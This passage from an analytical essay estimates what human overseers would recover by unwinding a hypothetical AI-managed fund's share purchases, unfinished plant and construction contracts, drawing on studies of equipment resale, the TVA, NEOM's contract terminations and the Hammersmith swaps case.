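Hong Kong disposed of its shares much faster. Its government had bought them in 1998 to support a falling market, and it sold them to the public as units in an exchange-traded fund. Observers have compared the Bank of Japan's options with this model of distributing stakes to retail investors (MNI, 2025). A public offering can reach households that own few shares or none, while a seller on the exchange depends on whoever is already trading there. Overseers selling one unpopular group of companies might attract less interest than Hong Kong did, because it was selling a popular index at a time of its own choosing.

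A public fund could go further and give the units away, since it invests on the citizens' behalf. The fund would then recover nothing, but its citizens would still have the wealth. Prices would fall only as much as people sold what they received. If households sold a quarter of the 200 billion in the first year, they would sell 50 billion, or 0.6 percent of the market. At a multiplier of 5, prices would fall by about 3 percent.

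Overseers could also move the shares to a different public body. A UBS economist told The Japan Times that he had expected the Bank of Japan to transfer its ETFs to the government, and *The Bank of Japan Must Define a Strategy for Its ETF Holdings* (Shibusawa and Poggi, 2025) suggests exchanging them for long-dated bonds issued by a new public vehicle. This needs no outside buyer and should have very little effect on prices. It would suit overseers who mistrust the AI manager but don't object to the state owning the companies.

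### What the invented fund would lose

The fund in the example wants to sell 200 billion of shares, or 2.5 percent of a market worth 8 trillion. If the price falls steadily during the sale, the fund's average sale price is halfway between the starting and final prices. The amounts below are in billions.

| Multiplier | Price fall | Shortfall on the shares sold | Recovery share on them | Markdown on the 4,600 kept |
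|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard models) | 0.25% | 0.25 | 99.9% | 11.5 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 98.75% | 115 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 12.5 | 93.75% | 575 |

The recovery share is high in every row. Even at a multiplier of 5, price impact lowers the recovery share for the whole rejected portfolio only from 60 percent to 57.5 percent. The markdown on the shares the fund keeps is 46 times the shortfall on the ones it sells because it keeps so many.

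In the table, the 200 billion is a share of the whole market. If the AI manager had concentrated it in companies worth 1 trillion altogether, the overseers would be selling 20 percent of those companies. With a multiplier of 1, prices would fall 20 percent and the shortfall would be 20 billion. The overseers therefore need to know which companies the manager holds as well as the total.

How long the fund takes to sell its shares depends on turnover, the value of all shares traded in a year. Japan's figures for 2025 imply a turnover of about 1,240 trillion yen, not far above the market's value, which *Central Bank's ETF sales* (The Japan News, 2025) put at 1,100 trillion. If the invented market's yearly turnover equals its value, the fund can sell 4 billion a year at the Bank of Japan's original pace of 0.05 percent of turnover, and will finish in 50 years. At 5 percent, it can sell 400 billion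 a year and finish in six months.

Those estimates are probably too favourable for a fund that owns 60 percent of the market. If the fund rarely trades, other investors would have to trade their 3.2 trillion of shares two and a half times a year to produce a turnover of 8 trillion. If they traded them only once a year, the sale would take 125 years at 0.05 percent and 15 months at 5 percent.

The price might fall further because only the outside investors can absorb the shares. If the multiplier applies to their holdings instead of the whole market, the price falls by 6.25 percent at a multiplier of 1 and by about 31 percent at 5. Nobody seems to have measured a multiplier in a market with such a dominant owner, so these figures are guesses extrapolated from published estimates for other markets. The falls would be smaller if the law allowed foreign investors to buy.

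### Paper losses and control

After a markdown of 575 billion, the companies still make the same goods, employ the same people and can pay the same dividends. If the fund never meant to sell those shares, it has lost very little that it could have used.

The 12.5 billion shortfall is a loss to the fund, but the buyers gain from it because they get the same future dividends for less money. The country as a whole is poorer if the buyers are foreigners, but not if they are its own savers.

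Some paper losses do become real. A fund that had borrowed against its shares might have to repay its loans early. A fund that pays citizens 3 percent of its market value each year would pay about 17 billion less after a markdown of 575 billion. Companies that planned to raise money by issuing new shares would get less for them and might build less. Private investors, who own the other 3.2 trillion, would lose 400 billion on paper, and those about to retire might have to sell at the lower price. Overseers should look at these effects before giving up a sale because of the headline figure.

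Instead of selling, a dominant owner can use the boards it elects to cancel an expansion, change a company's products or replace its managers, which small investors cannot do. Selling the rejected shares would reduce the fund's overall stake only from 60 to 57.5 percent, so the fund would still control most of the economy. If it did give up control of a company, the new owners might continue the plan that the overseers disliked.

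The Bank of Japan has not used its position in this way. It cannot vote directly on the shares inside its ETFs; the firms that run the funds vote instead. Shibusawa and Poggi object that the bank's silence effectively supports the status quo, and they want it to publish guidelines on voting. 塩村 proposes that the bank decide which funds to sell by how well their managers oversee companies. He cites a study by Japan's public pension fund, GPIF, which found a 6 percent difference in average market value between companies whose investors had discussed the make-up of the board with them and those whose investors had not. The discussions may not explain the whole difference, because the investors may have chosen more promising companies to talk to. A majority owner also has much more power over a company than these discussions involve.

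A fund can also take money out through dividends, without selling shares. In the year to March 2025 the Bank of Japan received about 1.4 trillion yen from its ETFs, more than twice what it later planned to raise each year by selling them. Dividends are less efficient when the fund owns only part of a company, because the other shareholders are paid too. A company in which the fund holds 60 percent must pay out 1.67 billion for every billion that reaches the fund, and it can no longer invest any of that money.

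Control also has limits, because company law generally protects minority shareholders from a majority owner who acts against their interests. The AI manager may also have filled company boards with directors who share its plans. Overriding the manager would not remove them, so the overseers would have to call shareholder meetings and vote them out. The inventory should therefore record the AI manager's votes as well as its purchases.

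Whether the overseers should sell the shares or redirect the company depends on what they object to. If they think the state should not own newspapers, replacing the directors will not satisfy them, and they have to find buyers or give the shares away. If they object to a steel company's expansion, they would do better to keep the shares and tell the board to stop, though that saves only the money the company has not yet spent.

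## Closing projects: resale value and lasting local effects

The hypothetical fund has already spent 200 billion on an unfinished plant. To get any of that back, the overseers must sell the plant or find another use for its parts. In the example so far, the amount recovered has been zero. Records from closed factories and bankrupt companies give a better estimate, though applying it to an AI manager is again an inference.

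### Why equipment loses value when it moves

A machine is worth most to a firm that does the work it suits, whereas a share pays the same dividend to any owner. Ramey and Shapiro (2001) describe a wind tunnel in *Displaced Capital* that could produce winds of up to 270 miles per hour. A company outside the aerospace industry bought it and rented it out for $900 an hour to customers such as architects and designers of bicycle helmets. Most of these customers needed only low wind speeds, so the tunnel's top speed was worth nothing to them. Economists use the term "asset specificity" for the degree to which an asset's value depends on one use or one user.

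Moving costs lower the resale price further, because the buyer has to pay to transport and reinstall the equipment. For example, a gantry profiler, which carries large pieces of a wing or fuselage to the cutting tool, is at least 75 feet long and weighs several tons.

Such a machine may also be useful to very few firms. The seller has to find them, let them inspect it and wait while they arrange the money. An auction takes only days, but the firm that would pay most may not be there. Ramey and Shapiro mention one profiler that cost $5 million new and sold at auction for $2,500.

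Some firms pay more up front to reduce this loss. Ramey and Shapiro heard at a car factory that the company had paid 10 or 15 percent extra for machine tools that were easy to reconfigure. Even those tools would probably lose some value in a new use.

### Three closed aerospace plants

American defence purchases of aerospace equipment more than tripled between 1977 and 1988, then fell back to their 1977 level by 1995 as the Cold War ended, and many plants closed. Ramey and Shapiro obtained the sales records of three plants in southern California, each owned by a different company. About 1,200 buyers paid 18.7 million dollars for more than 20,000 lots, from milling machines to cafeteria chairs.

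The researchers also knew what the company had paid, and when, for about 130 of the more expensive items, all from one plant. They adjusted each purchase price for later changes in equipment prices and for normal ageing, then compared it with the sale price. On average, the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost.

More specialised equipment resold for a smaller share of its purchase price. The researchers estimated that a forklift bought new for 100,000 dollars and resold immediately would bring in about 59,000, compared with 38,000 for a machine tool and 17,000 for a profiler at the same purchase price. Two very large items that had to be taken apart to be moved lost about 96 percent of their value. Poor quality probably doesn't explain these losses, because the plants were among the last their owners closed, the owners sold everything in them, and the industry generally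 maintains its machines well.

Other aerospace firms bought 24 percent of the equipment by value, although the industry accounted for less than 1 percent of American spending on new equipment. They paid about 40 percent more than outsiders for comparable items. Metalworking and machinery firms bought another 28 percent, and dealers 23 percent. Over a third of the equipment left California. Most of the equipment therefore found a use in another industry, but at a low price.

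Selling slowly seems to have raised the price of the equipment. One plant belonged to a company with plenty of cash, which spent four months selling equipment privately before holding an auction. Aerospace firms made two-thirds of the private purchases by value but only a tenth of those at the three plants' auctions. An aerospace firm that bought privately paid about 54 percent more than an outsider at auction. A second plant belonged to a heavily indebted company that held only auctions, and less than 5 percent of its equipment went to aerospace firms. The price comparison comes from a single plant, but it suggests that a public fund without debts should not sell in a hurry.

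At the plant with the private sale, production and employment fell by about 75 percent over four years before the company decided to close it, and another 13 months passed before the sales began. In an earlier slump, one facility ran at very low output for almost a decade without selling its equipment. Ramey and Shapiro think this may have been sensible, since selling would have meant a large loss and demand might have recovered. Overseers who stopped an unfinished plant would have no production to wind down, but they would still need time to find buyers.

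The companies sold none of the buildings at the two plants that had fully closed. Removing asbestos and meeting other environmental rules would often cost more than an old factory building would sell for, so owners demolish it. A new plant should not contain asbestos, but a building designed around one industrial process may be nearly as hard to sell.

### What bankrupt companies expect to recover

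Kermani and Ma's *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* uses American bankruptcy filings from 2000 to 2018 to cover nearly 50 industries rather than aerospace alone. A company reorganising under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code keeps operating, but it must by law estimate what its assets would bring if it closed and sold them, usually over six months to a year. Specialist appraisers commonly inspect the assets and work out the figures. In about 400 filings, Kermani and Ma compared these estimates with net book value, which is what the company paid for the assets minus depreciation so far.

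In the average industry, fixed assets such as land, buildings and equipment would fetch 35 percent of their net book value. The industry averages range from 4 percent for car dealers to 62 percent for transportation services. Restaurants are near the bottom, at 19 percent, because many rent their premises and own mainly the fittings. Some of these averages are unreliable because only about half of the industries had five or more filings.

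Three physical characteristics of assets account for nearly 40 percent of the variation in recovery rates between industries. Kermani and Ma measured mobility by the cost of transporting equipment relative to the cost of making it, customisation by the share of production costs spent on design, and durability by the rate of depreciation. Assets that were hard to move, heavily customised or quick to wear out fetched less. In their statistical model, cutting design costs to zero would raise the average recovery rate by 58 percentage points, compared with 12 points for transport costs and 11 for depreciation. Customisation therefore appears to matter most, although the 58 points are an extrapolation because no real industry has design costs of zero. An AI manager that orders a unique plant may be making the kind of purchase that is hardest to reverse.

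The 35 percent comes from appraisals, but actual sales mostly give similar results. For machinery and equipment in the aerospace industry, the filings imply a recovery of 32 percent, close to the 28 percent that Ramey and Shapiro found in real sales. Auctions of construction equipment brought in 55 percent of depreciated cost, compared with about 60 percent implied by the filings. A large bank told the researchers that lenders typically lend 20 to 30 percent of the book value of fixed assets.

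### Software, research and other intangible assets

A new plant's cost may also include software, research and staff training. Kermani and Ma put the average recovery rate on intangible assets at 25 percent, but *Intangible Asset Specificity* (Payne-Mann and Sloan, 2026) argues that the true figure is below 3 percent.

Payne-Mann and Sloan object to how the ratio treats intangible assets that a company developed itself. Accounting rules generally leave these off the balance sheet, so the book value covers almost only intangible assets bought from others, while the estimated sale proceeds can include both kinds. AMR, the parent of American Airlines, listed its routes, airport slots and gates at 0.87 billion dollars and expected to sell them for 3.66 billion, a recovery of 421 percent. Payne-Mann and Sloan added an estimate of AMR's own past spending to the book value, included some proceeds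 that the original figure had left out, and got 89 percent.

Payne-Mann and Sloan made similar corrections in 327 bankruptcies. They also included companies that had only home-grown intangible assets, which the original calculation had to omit because including them would have meant dividing by zero. The average across industries fell to 2.85 percent. This figure is rough because they counted all research spending and 30 percent of selling and administrative spending as investment, and assumed that nothing was recoverable in the 161 cases where the filing listed no intangible assets. But the correction is so large that these assumptions would have to be badly wrong to bring the average back to 25 percent. They do not dispute the 35 percent for fixed assets and use it in their own calculations.

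### What the invented plant would return

At a resale value of 35 percent of cost, the 200 billion plant returns 70 billion and loses 130 billion. The overseers had expected to recover or save 300 of the 500 billion they rejected. The plant's 70 billion raises that share from 60 to 74 percent, before subtracting any price impact on the shares and any payments to contractors. The plant and the shares cost the same, but the loss on the plant is about ten times the shortfall on the shares at a multiplier of 5.

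The result depends heavily on the type of plant. The amounts below are in billions.

| If the plant recovers as much as | Recovery share | Returned | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed assets of Lyondell Chemical, one large bankrupt company | 17% | 34 | 166 |
| Chemical industry average | 24% | 48 | 152 |
| Aerospace equipment in the California sales | 28% | 56 | 144 |
| Average industry | 35% | 70 | 130 |
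| Primary metals average | 43% | 86 | 114 |
| Electricity and gas average | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Transportation services average | 62% | 124 | 76 |

These figures do not subtract the overhead costs of selling, which Kermani and Ma put at 5 to 10 percent of the proceeds. On a sale of 70 billion, that would be 3.5 to 7 billion. The fund would also recover less if it had spent part of the money on intangible assets. If 40 of the 200 billion had gone on software, research and training, the fund would recover about 1 billion of that and 56 billion of the rest, or 57 billion in total.

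The figures also don't cover half-built plants. Some machines might still be in their crates, which would save the cost of dismantling them. But nobody can resell the labour that went into foundations and site preparation, and a buyer who wanted to finish the plant would have to trust work that somebody else had abandoned.

#### Bankruptcy may understate the value

A company that wants its creditors to accept a reorganisation has a reason to make closure look unattractive. Kermani and Ma doubt that this distorted the appraisals much, because the median company in their sample was already worth about twice as much in operation as in liquidation. About 40 percent of the data came from industries in the bottom quarter for revenue growth, so hard times are somewhat overrepresented. This probably has little effect on the average, because recovery rose by only about 1.5 points when an industry's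 growth was 10 percentage points higher.

Kermani and Ma checked their estimate against the accounts of solvent companies, which also sell equipment. One method gave a median recovery of 47 percent and another gave 31 percent. Both figures are imprecise because the accounts do not show the book value of what each company sold. They may also overstate how well equipment resells, because companies tend to keep assets that would sell badly. A patient public fund might recover more than 35 percent, but there is little evidence here that it would recover most of its money on an ordinary industrial plant.

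A rejected factory that already works would probably sell for more as a whole business than in pieces. Its staff, suppliers and customers are part of its value, and a sale in pieces loses them. Overseers should therefore look for a buyer for the whole business first.

#### A universal owner can move assets between its own firms

Because the invented fund owns 60 percent of the listed market, it probably has large stakes in the companies best able to use the plant's equipment. It could ask them what they need and hold the machines until they are ready. If companies in which it has a 60 percent stake paid 70 billion for equipment worth 90 billion to them, the fund would recover the 70 billion plus 60 percent of their 20 billion gain, or 82 billion in total.

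The aerospace sales show roughly how much a better match is worth. If the fund's companies paid 40 percent more than other buyers, the return would rise from 70 to 98 billion. This estimate is generous, since the 35 percent average presumably already includes some sales within the same industry.

Common ownership makes it easier to find a buyer, but it doesn't make a wind tunnel more useful to a designer of bicycle helmets. It can also hide a loss. If the overseers or a replacement manager made one of the fund's companies pay 150 billion for equipment worth 70 billion, the rejected project would appear to have recovered most of its cost. The loss would have moved to the buyer, whose minority shareholders would bear 40 percent of it. The overseers should therefore get an independent valuation of the equipment before they count a transfer as a recovery.

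#### Closing many plants at once lowers the price

The best buyer for a used machine is usually another firm in the same industry. If the overseers reject everything the AI manager built in that industry, the firms there may all be selling the same machines at once.

The aerospace plants closed while their industry was shrinking, which probably lowered resale prices. Ramey and Shapiro also report Pulvino's analysis of 391 used aircraft that airlines sold between 1978 and 1991, when air travel was expanding. After allowing for age, the discount was about 3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The state of the industry explains only part of the difference between the two cases, because aircraft are also unusually easy to resell. They can fly to the buyer, and many airlines use the same models.

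Kermani and Ma found a much milder effect of industry conditions. But their data cover ordinary good and bad years, not a case in which one owner with most of an economy's capital closed a large part of an industry. Resale prices might fall much further in that case.

Overseers could reduce the problem by halting construction everywhere at once and selling the equipment gradually, but the equipment would lose value before it was sold. Ramey and Shapiro estimate that a year-old machine loses about 9 percent of its value in a year, so the price would have to rise by about 10 percent to make a year's wait worthwhile, before storage costs. Machines may wear out more slowly in storage than in use, which would make waiting somewhat cheaper.

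### What remains after the plant has gone

The loss of 130 billion covers only the fund's own money. Workers also lose income when a plant closes, though in aerospace the proportion of income they lost was smaller than the proportion of value the machines lost. Ramey and Shapiro cite a RAND study of people who worked in California's aerospace industry in early 1989. Those who left their employer but had work in the state in every later quarter earned 4 to 5 percent less on average, and one in four lost 15 percent or more. The study could not follow people who moved away.

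A large investment can also change where other people work and build. Some of those changes fade when the money stops, but others last for decades.

#### The Tennessee Valley

The United States created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to modernise one of the country's poorest regions. The TVA built dams, a 650-mile canal and roads across 163 counties. The federal government spent about 20 billion dollars on it between 1934 and 2000, at 2000 prices, almost three-quarters of it between 1940 and 1958. At the peak, in the early 1950s, the subsidy was worth about 750 dollars a year to a typical household, or a tenth of its income. In 1959 Congress made the TVA's power system pay for itself, and the subsidies soon became negligible.

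In *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, Kline and Moretti (2013) used this history to test whether the effects of a subsidy outlast it. To estimate how the region would have developed without the TVA, they compared TVA counties with similar counties in regions where Congress had considered six more authorities on the same model but never approved them because of political infighting. They also used two other comparison groups and checked that, after allowing for initial differences, the counties had followed similar trends in the two decades before the programme.

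Between 1930 and 1960, the TVA raised employment in both farming and manufacturing. Over the next 40 years, the gains in farming disappeared, but manufacturing employment kept growing significantly faster than in the comparison counties through 2000. Since factories paid better than farms, the region's total income was higher for a long time.

Kline and Moretti attribute the difference to agglomeration economies, the productivity gains that firms and workers get from being near one another. Workers learn from their neighbours, and employers can hire from a larger pool. Once enough factories are in one place, others have a reason to come without a subsidy, but there is little reason to expect the same of farms.

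However, ending a subsidy is closer to an override than to a reversal. The dams and roads remained in place and useful, so the study cannot show how many factories would have stayed if somebody had removed them. It suggests that cutting off money to an AI manager's projects may be enough to undo some local effects but far from enough to undo others.

#### Germany's air hub

Before the Second World War, Germany's main air hub was Berlin. Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007), in *History and Industry Location*, studied how the country's division moved the hub to Frankfurt. Division and reunification had political causes unrelated to the airline business, which makes them a natural experiment. If Berlin had been the hub only because it was the best location, the hub should have moved back after reunification.

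*History and Industry Location* reports no evidence that the industry returned to Berlin after reunification in 1990, which ended about 40 years of division. The researchers also argue that the move did not result from changes in economic fundamentals, the underlying conditions that make one place more suitable than another. In their view, the industry could settle in either city and then stay there. A likely reason is that airlines want to fly where passengers can change to many other flights, so each has little reason to leave unless the others do too.

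An air hub may be an extreme case, because a country needs very few of them. Redding and colleagues cite earlier studies in which places returned to their old pattern. Davis and Weinstein found that the long-run size of cities and the location of industries withstood even large temporary shocks such as bombing. Brakman and colleagues found that the populations of West German cities recovered quickly from the destruction of the Second World War.

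The bombing lasted a few years and the division of Germany lasted decades, which makes it plausible that overseers who act early will leave fewer permanent effects. The studies don't establish this, because they also differ in what they measured, and none of them varied the length of the shock while keeping everything else the same.

#### Whether a lasting effect should be reversed

Lasting effects can be good or bad, so persistence alone is no reason to reverse them. Kline and Moretti estimate that the TVA's long-run national benefits were worth 23.8 billion dollars, against costs of 17.3 billion. It would have made little sense to close the region's factories in 1960 because the government had subsidised their arrival.

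Their estimate is also a reason not to move an industry back for its own sake. The national benefit came from the dams, roads and other infrastructure, which raised American manufacturing productivity by about 0.3 percent. Clustering made the Tennessee Valley richer, but equal losses elsewhere cancelled out the gains, because the factories would have been just as useful to their neighbours in other places. If this holds more generally, overseers who moved a cluster from one region to another would pay for the move without making the country more productive. Fairness might still be a reason to help the region that had lost out.

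Closing a plant also hurts suppliers who have built workshops beside it, and the resale figures give a rough idea of how much. If suppliers spent 30 billion and recover only 35 percent, they lose 19.5 billion, which the plant's resale value does not include. It is more useful to compare the region with the plant to the same region after the plant closes.

These effects will be hard to measure. Overseers could copy Kline and Moretti's method and compare the plant's region with sites that the AI manager considered but rejected, if someone kept a list of them. But the contrast between farming and manufacturing in the Tennessee Valley took decades to emerge, so a comparison after two or three years might find very little. And if the fund owns most of the economy, its other investments will have changed the comparison regions too.

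Some lasting effects are clearly harmful. If the plant pollutes a river, the damage grows every year it runs. Closing it may be worth a loss of 130 billion because that would prevent further harm, even though the river will not recover at once.

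## Ending contracts with firms: payments, law and trust

The hypothetical fund's AI manager has also signed contracts worth 100 billion for the work needed to finish the plant. The example so far has left out any payment to the contractors for cancelling them. Real contractors would want payment, and how much they could get depends on the contract, the law and how the overseers choose to cancel.

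### Five ways to deal with a signed contract

| Route | What the fund pays | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Perform the contract | The full price | The fund, if the finished work is worth less to it than the price |
| Renegotiate | Whatever both sides accept | Both, depending on who needs the deal more |
| Use a termination clause | The sum that the clause lays down | The fund pays the contractor's costs, and the contractor usually loses some future profit |
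| Break the contract | Damages | Mostly the fund, though the contractor may wait years for the money |
| Have a court declare the contract void | Nothing more under the contract, though each side may have to return what it received | Mostly the contractor |

A fund that owns most of an economy has more to offer in a renegotiation than other clients do. It can give a builder who loses the plant a railway or a hospital to build instead, which keeps the builder's staff and machines busy and reduces the builder's claim. The fund also gains less from haggling. If it owned 60 percent of the contractors, talking a payment down by 10 billion would cost it about 6 billion as their owner.

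Breaking a contract normally costs more than ending it under a clause that allows it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an American contractor whose government client terminates wrongfully can recover its costs, a reasonable profit on the work it did, and the profit it would have made on the rest. If the government terminates properly, the contractor gets no profit on the unfinished work.

### What termination clauses pay

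The United States government writes into its contracts a right to end them, known as termination for convenience. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause for fixed-price work, *52.249-2 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2026), lets an official end all or part of a contract after deciding that this is in the government's interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. Congress made similar rules for navy contracts in the First World War and for war contracts generally in 1944.

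Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government pays the contract price for anything finished and accepted. For unfinished work, it pays what the contractor has spent, including on preparations, plus a profit on that spending and the cost of settling with subcontractors. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, also lists the cost of disposing of inventories. The contractor generally can't claim the profit it expected on the remaining work. The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience* explains that termination is not a breach because the government has a right to terminate.

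The amount owed can still be disputed. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 49.2* (2026) describes fair compensation as a matter of judgement that "cannot be measured exactly". Contractors may also dispute whether the government properly used its right to end a contract. After the Trump administration ended most of the large contracts of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, contractors considered claiming breach, according to Pillsbury, especially where nothing showed that officials had assessed each contract independently. Overseers who cancelled every contract an AI manager had signed might face the same claim, so they should record a reason for ending each one.

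Builders in many other countries use model contracts from FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Termination For Convenience Under The New UAE Civil Code* (2026) compares what the contractor receives under three of them when the client ends the contract for convenience. The contractor gets no profit on work it has not done under the 1999 Red Book, but does under the 2017 edition. The 2021 Green Book, a short form, sets that lost profit at 10 percent of the value of the work not done. It also entitles the contractor to its costs of leaving and other costs it reasonably incurred because it expected to finish.

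To apply these rules to the invented fund, suppose its contractors would have spent 90 billion on the work and kept 10 billion as profit. They have spent 8 billion on preparations so far, and leaving the site and settling with subcontractors will cost another 5 billion.

| Rule | Termination payment, billions |
|---|---|
| 1999 Red Book: costs only | 13 |
| US federal clause: costs, plus profit on the 8 already spent | about 14 |
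| 2017 Red Book: costs plus lost profit | 23 |
| 2021 Green Book: costs plus 10% of unexecuted work | 23 |

A payment of 25 percent is therefore a slightly pessimistic assumption. Cancelling the 100 billion of contracts would then cost 25 billion and save the other 75 billion. The overseers would also recover 200 billion from the shares and 70 billion from the plant, so they would recover or save 345 of the 500 billion in total. That lowers the recovery share from 74 to 69 percent, before counting any price impact on the shares.

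The fund might also owe less if the contractors found other work. A new civil code in the United Arab Emirates, in force since June 2026, lets clients withdraw from construction contracts if they pay for the contractor's expenses, completed work and lost profit. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, the court must deduct what the contractor earns by using the freed time elsewhere. If the contractors in the example made 6 billion in profit from replacement work, a payment of 23 billion would fall to 17 billion. The deduction would help the fund less in a slump, or if the fund had cancelled so many projects that nobody else was building.

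### NEOM, a state fund reversing its own programme

NEOM is a planned city and economic zone in north-western Saudi Arabia. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns the company building it and in 2024 expected the work to cost about $500 billion, according to Financial Express' *From futuristic megacity to major reset*. Its best-known part, The Line, was to be a pair of mirrored skyscrapers 170 kilometres long. NEOM's executives once planned for 1.5 million residents by 2030. In May, Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi's NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030* that the target is now at most 100,000.

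The cutbacks followed a review by Aiman al-Mudaifer, who took over as chief executive in 2025. Saudi Arabia had run budget deficits for years and attracted less foreign investment than it wanted. Martin's unnamed sources told him that The Line, the mountain resort Trojena and the tourist resorts on the Red Sea coast would get no new money until after 2030. The finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, had said publicly the year before that the government would defer or cancel projects "without blinking" if it needed to.

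In June 2026 Semafor reported that NEOM had spent 64 billion dollars, and that its budget for 2026 to 2030 included 60 billion riyals (16 billion dollars) for ending long-term contracts and 40 billion riyals (about 10.7 billion dollars) for new development. These figures come from unnamed people, NEOM did not comment, and the final payments depend on negotiations. A month earlier Martin had reported only about 3 billion dollars for Oxagon, NEOM's industrial city, which was to receive most of the new money in the June figures. Both development figures are lower than the amount budgeted for ending contracts.

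The 16 billion dollars would add a quarter to the 64 billion NEOM had already spent. A termination rate like the 25 percent in the example can't be calculated from it, because the total value of the contracts to be ended is not public. Not all of the 64 billion is wasted. Oxagon's port became an important route for imports during the Iran war, and a green hydrogen plant worth 8.4 billion dollars is nearly finished.

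#### What the contractors disclosed

Contractors' own announcements are firmer evidence, though they cover only a few contracts. The largest of these, worth about 4.7 billion dollars (Zawya, 2026), was with Webuild, an Italian builder, for three dams, a lake and a building called The Bow at Trojena. Webuild announced in *Update on Trojena contract in Saudi Arabia (Neom)* (2026) that NEOM had used its right to terminate for convenience, effective 29 March, with the work about 30 percent complete and 2.8 billion euros' worth left to do. NEOM would reimburse Webuild for its costs so far and for leaving the site.

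The work left on that contract was worth about 3.24 billion dollars. If nobody would buy the three unfinished dams, NEOM's recovery share is at most 69 percent, and the cost of sending workers and machines home lowers it further. Two months later NEOM ended Webuild's contract for a high-speed railway, which was about 20 percent complete, with 1 billion euros' worth of work left. Webuild again said in *NEOM, Saudi Arabia* (2026) that the client would cover its costs, and added that it had no work left at NEOM.

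Webuild seems to have coped well. In July it still forecast revenue of more than 13.6 billion euros for 2026, about the same as the year before, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Webuild*. It said this forecast fully allowed for the cancellations. South Korea's Hyundai Engineering & Construction, which lost a tunnel contract, told investors it had settled for the completed work without a loss. Neither statement means the company received the profit it had hoped to make on the unfinished work.

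Eversendai, a Malaysian steel contractor, had more at stake. Zawya reports that its order book fell from about 4.6 billion ringgit to about 2 billion once it removed the remaining work on Trojena's ski village. In March, Eversendai had still said only that it was confident NEOM would compensate its claims fairly. A termination payment matters more to a company that loses half its orders than to one with 50 billion euros of other work, and a late payment could ruin the smaller company.

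#### Cancelled contracts and "no cancelled projects"

In April 2026, after all three companies had disclosed terminations, the PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, said in an interview that the fund had not cancelled any projects at NEOM. Zawya reports that he described the changes as a reorganisation of spending. He could be right, because a client can end every contract for a resort and still say it will build it one day. Overseers should therefore list contracts in their inventory rather than rely on project names. A project marked "deferred" may already have cost the fund a termination payment, and it will need new contractors if it ever resumes.

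The cutbacks continued. In October, The Straits Times' *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venues* reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the stadium, estimated to cost 2.5 billion dollars, was on hold indefinitely. In November, Diriyah, another of the PIF's large developments, cancelled a hotel contract awarded earlier in the year, according to MEED's *Diriyah cancels construction contract for One Hotel* (2026).

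Unlike an override of an AI manager, NEOM's cutbacks came from the same leadership as its plans. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman unveiled the project and chairs both NEOM and the PIF. He also had years to make the cuts gradually. Overseers who had just found an AI manager untrustworthy might have to end many more contracts at once, and contractors would have less reason to wait for their money.

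#### When the company that signed has no money

People with contracts fared worse when the PIF withdrew from LIV Golf, a breakaway golf league. The fund had put $5 billion into the league and announced in 2026 that it would stop funding it after that year's season. LIV then filed for bankruptcy owing millions of dollars to top players, according to EnterpriseAM's *MIS receives second Humain work order* (2026). Under a rescue plan that still needed court approval in October, new lenders would provide money and the players would become part-owners.

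Overseers could do something similar if the AI manager had signed contracts through subsidiaries. They would stop funding the subsidiary and leave its creditors to share what it had. This could be far cheaper for the fund than a termination payment of 25 billion, but the contractors would bear the loss. They would presumably demand a guarantee from the fund itself next time.

### When a court declares the contracts void

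Contractors can lose even more when a court rules that the client never had the power to sign. This happened to banks that had dealt with British local councils in the 1980s, in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council*.

The contracts were mostly interest-rate swaps. In a swap, two parties agree to exchange interest payments on a sum that neither lends to the other. One pays a fixed rate and the other pays a rate that follows the market. If the sum is 100 million pounds, the fixed rate is 10 percent and the market rate rises to 15 percent, the party paying the market rate owes a net 5 million pounds a year. A council with debts can use a swap to protect itself against changing interest rates, but it can also use one to bet on them.

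The London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham bet heavily on interest rates falling. It made almost 600 swaps and similar deals on sums totalling about 6 billion pounds, although its debts were only about 390 million. But the Bank of England's rate doubled from 7.5 percent in the middle of 1988 to 15 percent in October 1989.

Anthony Hazell, the council's auditor, asked the courts to declare the deals unlawful. The Divisional Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal would have allowed swaps that managed the risk on the council's real debts. In January 1991 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that councils had no power to make any swaps. Parliament had laid down in detail how councils could borrow, and swaps were not part of that scheme. The Lords also rejected the argument that swaps were incidental to borrowing.

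More than 130 councils had made such deals with dozens of banks. Estimates of the banks' combined loss run to around 600 million pounds. Many banks had hedged with opposite swaps that remained binding, so a bank could lose the money a council owed it while still paying out on the hedge. The gain went to local taxpayers, who would otherwise have had to cover the councils' losses.

After the ruling, the courts spent much of the next decade deciding who had to return what. In *Westdeutsche Landesbank v Islington* (1996), a German bank had paid Islington council 2.5 million pounds at the start of a swap and received about 1.35 million back before the payments stopped. The council had to return the difference of about 1.15 million, but the Lords allowed only simple interest on it. In *Guinness Mahon v Kensington and Chelsea* (1998), the Court of Appeal let a bank recover its net payments even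 though both sides had performed the swap to the end. Later that year, in *Kleinwort Benson v Lincoln City Council*, the Lords abolished the old rule against reclaiming money paid because of a mistake about the law. This allowed banks to pursue some payments made more than six years earlier.

#### Whether an AI manager's contracts could be void

If the invented fund persuaded a court that its 100 billion of contracts were void, it would save the full amount, apart from anything it owed for benefits it had received. The contractors would bear the 8 billion they had spent on preparations and the 5 billion it would cost to wind up, and they would lose the 10 billion of profit they had expected. For the fund alone, this looks better than paying 25 billion to terminate the contracts.

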